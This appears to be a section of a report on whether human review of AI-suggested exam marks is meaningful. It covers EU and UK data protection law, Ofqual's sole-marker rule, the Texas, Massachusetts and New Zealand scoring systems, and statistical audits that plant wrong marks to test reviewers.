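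When Article 22 applies, the decision is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. This is true even if the person does not object. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An introductory passage of the GDPR adds that solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child. This matters to schools, although such passages guide how the law is interpreted and do not create separate duties.

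The Commission also proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the proposal to weaken the article. Schools should check the outcome of those negotiations before relying on the present wording.

### A teacher who accepts nearly every mark

Suppose software suggests marks for a school-leaving exam and a teacher accepts 97 out of 100. The marks determine which universities the students can attend, so they probably affect the students significantly. If the teacher's decisions draw strongly on the suggested marks, the reasoning in SCHUFA supports treating the suggested mark itself as the automated decision.

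The school has two possible replies. One is that SCHUFA involved two organisations, and part of the court's reasoning was that neither would otherwise have to explain the score. A school that runs the software and awards the mark is responsible for both steps, so this concern applies less. But this reply does not show that the teacher made a real decision, and a court could still examine whether the school's process was automated in practice.

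The better reply is that the teacher may agree with the software for good reasons. A mathematics teacher who works through every answer could accept 97 correct marks without relying on the software. The case therefore depends on how much the suggested marks change the teacher's marks, which the acceptance rate alone does not measure.

The school can estimate this by having the same teacher mark a comparable batch without seeing the software's marks. Suppose the teacher's blind marks match the software's on 60 scripts out of 100. Then

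acceptance rate − blind agreement rate = 97% − 60% = 37 percentage points

The suggestion appears to have changed at least 37 marks in every 100, which would be strong evidence of reliance. The same acceptance rate would be much less worrying if blind agreement were 95%. The CJEU set no percentage above which reliance becomes strong. Its phrase "almost all cases" described how often a low score led to refusal, not how often a reviewer agreed with a machine.

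SCHUFA also restates the GDPR's principle that the organisation responsible for the data must be able to demonstrate that it follows the rules. For a school, a record of the marks teachers gave before seeing the software's marks is better evidence of this than a log of approvals.

### Human involvement under UK data protection law

Since 5 February 2026, the United Kingdom has generally permitted solely automated decisions with significant effects, with safeguards such as ways to get human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that new Articles 22A to 22D replaced the British version of Article 22, which generally prohibited such decisions.

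UK data protection law defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces this law, explains the definition in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* lists awarding grades as something that may have a significant effect. Under this guidance, the person involved should understand the system, consider the relevant information and have the authority to change the result. These conditions apply to every decision, and the institution should record how the person was involved.

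| Gate | Meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft |
|---|---|
| Review of every mark | Yes, if the reviewer considers the work and can change the mark |
| Independent double marking | Yes, if the person's mark can affect the result |
| Random sampling | Only for scripts in the sample |
| Escalation | Only for scripts sent to a person |
| Challenge | No, because it comes after the result has taken effect |

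The table applies the ICO's general criteria to marking. A school that reads a random tenth of its scripts has therefore made solely automated decisions about the rest, even if it reads that tenth carefully. UK law may still allow this if the school provides the required safeguards. Stricter conditions apply when a decision uses sensitive information, which could matter if students write about their health or religion.

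These criteria could still change. The guidance was not yet final in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). The ICO must also produce a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account.

### Ofqual's rule for exams in England

Data protection law may allow an exam board to release marks that no person has considered, but Ofqual does not. In September 2023 it wrote to all the awarding organisations it regulates to confirm that AI may not be the sole marker of students' work (Ofqual, 2024). It objected that such marking lacked human judgement and could introduce bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency.

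The ban on AI as the sole marker follows partly from Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes as a "person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". The document applies the ban to work that schools and colleges mark themselves, as well as to exams that the awarding organisation marks. In slides for exams officers, Ofqual (2026) confirmed that the ban covers every component of a qualification, including coursework.

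Ofqual's policy does not count a system as AI if it can only apply marking rules set by human experts. A program that checks multiple-choice answers against a key can therefore still mark alone.

The position is less clear when software suggests a mark and a teacher checks it. Ofqual's policy rules out AI as the "sole" marker, but Williamson writes that using AI as the "sole or primary marker" would break the current rules. If software proposes every mark and reviewers rarely change one, the software looks like the primary marker. The working paper leaves open how much human involvement would be enough.

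Some awarding organisations already expect teachers to use AI for marks that count. City & Guilds' *Assessment marking using AI with confidence* advises staff on using AI to reduce the workload of marking their own students' work, with quality checks within the college and by City & Guilds. A college following this advice would be wise to have the teacher mark first, so that the software is clearly not the primary marker.

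Ofqual does not expect to relax the rule soon. In January 2026 it described AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, though promising for quality assurance and training markers. Dyson (2026) reports in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, has since called for laws and regulations to make clear what AI may and may not do.

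### University marks and academic judgement

Ofqual's marking rules do not cover university degrees. A student in England or Wales whose complaint to their university fails can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but it cannot consider complaints about academic judgement. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that universities could lose this protection from such complaints if they automate their marking.

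The OIA describes academic judgement as a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential. A student cannot ask the OIA to change a 58 to a 62, but can ask it to examine whether the university followed a fair process. Wonkhe treats "who, or what, decided this mark?" as a question of fact that the OIA could investigate. If a lecturer clicked through a list of suggested marks, the university may struggle to show that an expert formed an opinion.

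In one OIA case, an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA considered it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to the result of an AI-detection tool. A marker's account would be less helpful to a university whose official process used AI to propose marks. The case did not involve approved AI marking, so Wonkhe's argument remains a prediction.

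Saving time therefore also carries a legal risk, because a lecturer who saves a lot of work may no longer be exercising academic judgement. The university could reduce this risk by having lecturers record a mark and a short reason before seeing the software's output.

### The Texas rule

Texas requires humans to mark at least a quarter of the written answers on its English-language tests, but it sets no standard of human involvement for each result. The scoring engine may decide the rest of the scores on those tests alone.

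If the ICO's draft criteria applied there, those scores would lack meaningful human involvement, even though districts can request a human rescore afterwards. Ofqual's rule against a sole AI marker would probably prohibit the arrangement too.

But Texas has the advantage of testing its engine against human scorers before using it, and the people who score real answers work blind. An English college can satisfy the sole-marker rule by having a teacher review every suggested mark, even if anchoring makes that review less independent than a Texas scorer's.

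### Athletes' scores

The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists eight high-risk areas under the Act, including education and employment but not sport. A system that scores gymnasts at a world championship is probably outside the high-risk rules, because it does not evaluate learning outcomes and the gymnasts do not normally work for the federation that judges them.

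The same camera system could be high-risk if a school used it to grade a physical education exam, because it would then be evaluating learning outcomes. Software that a football club used to evaluate its contracted players could also be high-risk, under the employment rules.

Data protection law can cover competitions that the high-risk rules do not. Film and joint measurements of a named gymnast are personal data, and the GDPR probably applied to the championships in Rotterdam because they took place in the EU. Human officials are now responsible for every score. If they adopted the software's readings in almost every disputed case, an athlete could use the reasoning in SCHUFA to argue that the software had made the decision. She would also have to show that the result affected her significantly, for example by losing her prize money or an Olympic place.

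If World Gymnastics carried out its president's plan to have no judges, the point would be harder to avoid. The federation might claim that its contract with the athletes made automated scoring necessary, but human panels have scored gymnastics without it for decades. The athletes' explicit consent would be doubtful if their only alternative were to miss the competition.

For most disputes, the federation's own rules matter more. The Court of Arbitration for Sport normally refuses to reconsider a judge's decision about a performance, much as the OIA refuses to reconsider a mark. But in the Jordan Chiles case it enforced a rule of procedure, the deadline for an inquiry. If a federation's rules required a judge to decide each score, an athlete might argue that a judge who simply copied the software's score had broken such a rule. No ruling described here has tested this argument. A federation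 that uses such software should therefore write down who decides the score, when they may see a measurement, and whether they may reject it.

### What the rules demand about errors

Most of the rules are more specific about the person than about whether that person catches wrong marks.

| Rule | Demands about the person | Demands about errors |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Competence, training, authority and support | The supplier must declare the software's accuracy |
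| GDPR, Article 22 | A real decision, or human intervention on request under some exceptions | Safeguards must include steps to minimise errors |
| ICO's draft | Understanding of the system, and authority to change each result | No error rate; a record of the person's involvement |
| Ofqual | A person must make the judgement | Assessors must apply the criteria accurately and consistently |
| Texas | People must score at least a quarter of the English-language answers | The engine must match people as often as they match each other |

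None of these rules requires reviewers to correct a minimum share of the wrong marks that software suggests. Ofqual comes closest, because it requires the marking as a whole to be accurate. The AI Act's accuracy figures describe the software before review, and the Texas figures compare the engine with human scorers.

Suppose two exam boards each appoint trained examiners with full authority to override its marking software, and the software at each board gives 100 wrong marks. The examiners at one board correct 90 of them, and those at the other correct 20. Both boards could show an inspector the same job descriptions, training certificates and signed approvals, although one released 10 wrong marks and the other released 80.

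## Testing whether the check works, and keeps working

An inspector trying to tell those two exam boards apart might start with the override rate, the share of suggested marks that reviewers changed. Most marking software can report this rate, but it depends on both the machine's accuracy and the reviewers' vigilance, as did the 88% agreement in the University of Michigan trial.

### Three explanations for a 3% override rate

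Suppose reviewers check every suggested mark in an exam. With e, d and f as before (the machine's error rate, the share of wrong marks that reviewers correct, and the share of correct marks that they spoil),

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Many combinations of the three give the same rate. In each invented case below, reviewers override 30 marks out of 1,000.

| Case | Machine's wrong marks | Corrected | Correct marks spoiled | Wrong marks released |
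|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate machine, thorough review | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaccurate machine, weak review | 120 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Reviewers mostly change correct marks | 50 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 6% to 3% over a year, the supplier may have improved the software, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely.

Challenges to scores produce a similar figure. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that rescoring changed less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers in Texas. This is not an error rate, because schools never asked for most of the answers to be rescored.

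### An audit procedure

An institution can audit a supervision gate in use as follows.

1. Define a wrong mark before collecting any data, for example as one more than five points from the mark a panel of examiners agrees on, or on the other side of a grade boundary.
2. Take past scripts that the panel has marked. Attach wrong suggested marks to some and correct ones to the rest, and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary queue. This measures both d and f.
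3. Draw a random sample of scripts after the final marks are set, including scripts that no reviewer read. Have two experienced markers re-mark them without seeing any earlier mark, and let the panel settle their differences.
4. Draw extra scripts from near the important grade boundaries and from small groups of students, since a random sample will contain few of either. Report their results separately.
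5. Compare how often reviewers correct marks that are too harsh and marks that are too lenient. The Greek experiment gives a reason to expect a difference.
6. Compare the time each reviewer spent on a script with the time needed to read it. Even a long time does not show that they judged it well.
7. Repeat the audit every year, and whenever the model, prompt, rubric, type of question or review screen changes.

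The planted errors should resemble mistakes the machine made in earlier trials. Reviewers will easily notice a mark of 12 on an essay that deserves 65, but the machine may seldom make such an error. Some of the scripts should contain unusual work, where the machine is most likely to give a wrong mark with high confidence.

The errors should also appear throughout a marking session. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. A reviewer who has just accepted fifty correct marks may be less alert to the next incorrect one.

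The re-marking has to be blind because seeing the same suggested mark can anchor markers and make them agree. Beck and colleagues point out that studies of other tasks often use agreement between reviewers to judge the quality of machine-assisted work, which may overestimate that quality when the reviewers have all seen the same suggestions.

### A worked audit

In a hypothetical audit, a university plants 40 wrong marks and its reviewers correct 26 of them, or 65%. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% interval for the true correction rate is wide, from about 50% to 78%.

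The number of additional planted errors the university needs depends on the standard it has set. The last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of a clear answer, assuming the true rate is 65%.

| Required share corrected | What 26 out of 40 shows | Planted errors needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | The gate falls short | 40 are enough |
| 60% | Unclear | About 740 |
| 50% | Probably meets the standard | About 85 |

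Few institutions could plant 740 errors. If the result is that close to the required standard, the university would do better to improve the gate, for example by introducing blind first marking, and then test it again.

The interval also assumes that corrections are independent, but a careless reviewer will miss several errors. If five reviewers each checked eight errors and differed moderately in how careful they were, the 40 errors might give only as much information as 24 independent ones. The interval would then run from about 45% to 81%. Eight errors are far too few to judge an individual reviewer.

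Suppose that 20 of the 40 planted marks were too harsh and 20 too lenient, and that reviewers corrected 10 of the harsh marks and 16 of the lenient ones. The correction rates differ by 30 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 53, so the true difference could be close to zero. The university would need about 40 errors of each kind to have a good chance of confirming a 30-point difference.

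The university can now use its override rate to estimate how many wrong marks remain. Suppose the reviewers checked 4,000 real scripts and overrode 120 marks, and the panel agrees with all 120 changes. If the reviewers also catch 65% of real errors, the machine made about 120 / 0.65 ≈ 185 errors, so about 65 wrong marks remain, or 1.6% of the total. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate d, that number could be between 34 and 120, or at most 3% of the total.

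Blind re-marking tests that estimate. Suppose it finds 12 wrong marks in a random sample of 200, which is 6%, with an interval from about 3.5% to 10%. This is more than expected from the planted errors, most likely because the real errors were harder to notice. A rate of 6% implies about 240 wrong marks in the whole exam. Adding the 120 that reviewers corrected gives about 360 machine errors, so the reviewers caught only a third of them. The university should rely on this lower catch rate and plant less obvious errors next time.

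### The ethics of planting errors

Exam boards in England already check whether examiners are marking to standard by inserting scripts with agreed marks, known as seeds, among those the examiners mark on screen. A planted error goes further because it shows the reviewer a mark that the institution knows is wrong.

A planted error must never change a student's result. If the university put a false mark on a live script and the reviewer missed it, the student's result would be wrong unless somebody remembered to remove the mark. The university can avoid this by planting errors in copies of past scripts under invented candidate numbers. It should remove names and other identifying details from the copies, and the software should keep the copies out of the results file whatever the reviewer decides.

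Reviewers should also be treated fairly. The university can tell them in advance that some suggested marks will be deliberately wrong, without saying which ones. This makes the test less deceptive but may make reviewers more careful than usual, so the test could overstate how well the check works. Planting a few errors throughout the year reduces this problem, because any extra care becomes part of ordinary reviewing.

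The university should pay for the extra time and agree with staff, before starting, how the results will be used. If managers discipline someone over a few missed errors, reviewers will have a reason to override any mark that looks suspicious, and f will rise. Showing each reviewer the errors they missed, and publishing results only for the group, is fairer and more useful. If most reviewers miss the same error, the cause is probably the rubric, the screen or the time allowed.

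### The 2025 scoring error in Massachusetts

Testing reviewers does not protect against every failure, as the state tests in the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS) showed in 2025. According to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's education department (DESE), a computer gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and trained people give 10% of them a "read-behind" score. In grade 10, a computer and a person each score every essay.

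Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) describes how the error was discovered. Every year the department sends preliminary results to school districts and gives them time to report problems. In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit her students' essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

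The district alerted the department, and the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department also rechecked the score distributions in randomly selected batches. It said about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had been wrongly scored, attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue, and said it had resolved the problem in early August. Families normally receive full reports in the autumn, so the correction came in time for most purposes.

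The department also said the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. This does not fit the total, since 1,400 essays across 145 districts averages nearly ten per district.

If the faulty scores were spread evenly, a 10% read-behind would have included about 140 of them, but a teacher's report led to the investigation. Those 140 essays may have been overlooked because they were so few in a sample of 75,000. If people and the computer normally gave identical scores to 70% of essays, the fault would have lowered that figure only to about 69.9%. An alarm for large gaps on individual essays, such as a zero from the computer and a six from a person, would be far more sensitive than the overall rate of identical scores.

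Two other checks could have helped. The contractor could rescore a set of essays with known scores every day and stop if any score changed. This works well when a fault affects a whole batch, but a set of 20 has only about a 4% chance of revealing a fault that affects one essay in 500 at random. The contractor could also send every long essay that scored zero to a person. This would cost little and would probably have caught the worst of the Lowell scores, though not the other two.

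Crocker-Roberge suggested that having humans score 10% of essays might not yet be enough for high-stakes results. A larger sample would protect more individual students, but to detect a fault in the system, the state probably needs better alerts more than a larger sample. The teacher had the advantage of knowing what her students could do. That is also a reason to send provisional marks to teachers before releasing them to students.

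### New Zealand's literacy test

New Zealand has kept more people in the marking process and commissioned outside reviews of its scoring engine. Students must pass tests in reading, writing and mathematics to gain the National Certificate of Educational Achievement (NCEA), the country's main school qualification. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) began using automated scoring for the writing test in 2025. According to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, the aim was to return results faster so that schools could help students before their next attempt. Automated scoring and other changes brought results forward by 3.5 to 4.5 weeks.

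NZQA reported in an official briefing that the machine and the regular human markers agreed on about 80% of results in a 2024 pilot with about 35,000 responses. For comparison, NZQA said that people agreed with each other 87% of the time in check marking of external exams and 75% of the time in moderation of work that schools had assessed. Both of these figures come from other kinds of assessment, so neither measures how often two people would agree on this test.

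Because a fifth of the results differed, it mattered which scripts people checked. In 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025), NZQA's chief executive, Klinkum, said that people would mark at least 20,000 scripts on either side of the pass mark, and that the human mark would prevail. NZQA's *AI in assessment* states that people check-marked more than a third of the roughly 55,000 scripts that May.

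*NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) examined the first test of 2026, when NZQA used its own engine for live marking. People marked about 16,500 scripts, or 30%, without seeing the engine's scores.

| Scripts sent to people | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Low confidence or a safety concern | 5,500 |
| Very low or very high scores | Up to 1,000 |
| Near the pass mark | 10,000 |

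Each script has two answers, and markers score each answer from 0 to 4 on accuracy, content, language and structure. The engine and the human marker gave the same score 79.6% of the time and were within one point 99.8% of the time. This 79.6% measures something different from the pilot's 80%, which concerned whether the student passed.

It also needs a baseline. The published cross-tables imply that people gave a 3 for content to about 74% of the answers. A program that gave every answer a 3 would therefore match them about 74% of the time, compared with 83% for the engine. The engine gave a 4, the top score, to only 52% of the answers that people gave a 4 for content. Human scores contain errors too, so some of these answers may not have deserved a 4. Still, overall agreement can be high even when agreement on the best work is much lower.

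The engine also separated the four qualities less clearly than people did. Its scores for content, language and structure correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for human scores. A student with good ideas in a muddled order may therefore receive nearly the same score for content and structure, which could make the feedback misleading even if the total is right.

On average, the engine's total for an answer was 0.29 points out of 16 below the human total. Dong and Darr found no substantial difference between groups of students in how closely the engine and human markers agreed. However, on all four questions, the engine's scores put Pacific students slightly further behind other students than the human scores did. The extra gap adds up to about a fifth or a quarter of a point on the whole 32-point test. This could matter to a student at the pass mark, but people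 mark many of those scripts anyway.

None of the three groups of scripts in the table was a random sample. Dong and Darr warn that their figures do not estimate the engine's performance on all scripts, and suggest adding 500 to 1,000 scripts drawn at random. If about 5% of marks were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 scripts would estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The Texas Education Agency already tests its engine on such a sample.

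Another of their suggestions could weaken the gate. Because agreement was high on scripts near the pass mark, they say NZQA could consider having fewer people mark them, or letting reviewers see the engine's scores instead of marking blind. If reviewers saw the scores, anchoring would do the most harm on these scripts, where a small error decides whether a student passes, and NZQA would lose its best evidence of the engine's accuracy. If NZQA needs to save labour, it would be safer to have people mark fewer of these scripts and keep the marking blind.

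### The teachers' union and professional learning

The Otago Daily Times reports on a paper for the conference of the Post Primary Teachers' Association, the secondary teachers' union. According to the conference paper, 100 people check-marked the tests for NZQA in 2024 but only 34 in 2026, partly because of automated marking. The paper accepts NZQA's claim of 80% agreement or better, and describes it as at least as good as agreement between people. That is a more favourable comparison than NZQA's own, which is with the 87% for external exams.

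The union objects mainly because teachers learn from marking. Teachers who mark external assessments say the work deepens their understanding of standards, students' answers and test design. The paper argues that the profession learns and keeps its standards through marking, and that many teachers get to know their students this way. It opposes full automation of high-stakes marking but supports a hybrid in which teachers keep control. Some union members welcome the time AI could save, provided a teacher remains responsible.

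Check markers for a national test seldom mark their own students' scripts, so if there are fewer of them, the main effect is that fewer teachers bring knowledge of the standard back to their schools. Automating the marking of coursework would affect what teachers know about their own classes, and the education minister, Erica Stanford, wants NZQA to be able to automate it by 2028. The union's paper reports what teachers say they gain from marking, so it does not measure how much judgement they would lose.

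### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Some of the clearest measurements of skill loss come from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The study was observational, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall.

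Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less automation than usual. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, if a little rusty. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument.

Marking is closer to this kind of thinking than to hand-flying, which is a reason for concern. But the studies apply only partly to marking. The doctors searched moving images under time pressure, whereas a marker can reread a paragraph. A missed growth is also a clearer failure than a disputed essay mark. The risk is probably greatest for reviewers who always see a suggested mark. New Zealand's remaining check markers still practise the whole task because they mark blind, but the teachers who no longer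 mark for the test lose that practice.

Markers may also lose motivation. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which working with AI improved people's immediate performance but left them less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. A bored marker may perform worse without having lost any skill.

An institution can measure this with the tests it uses to select markers. In Massachusetts, for example, scorers must mark a qualifying set accurately, in at most two attempts, before they may score a question. If reviewers marked a comparable set blind every year, a steady decline would show up before it did much harm. The institution could test whether the software was the cause by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to mark a tenth of their scripts without any suggestion, then comparing the two groups a year later.

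Some blind marking is also needed to keep the machine working. For at least five years, New Hampshire used automated scoring for most of the essays in its state writing tests. In 2024 it introduced new essay questions that the engine had not been trained on, so the state returned to human scoring for a year, according to *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* (Gibson, 2024). The state planned to train the next version of the engine on those human scores. If the people who supply such scores no longer judge the standard accurately, the engine will learn their mistakes, and comparing it with the same people later may not reveal them. An exam board can guard against this by keeping a set of old scripts with agreed marks and having both new and current markers score them.
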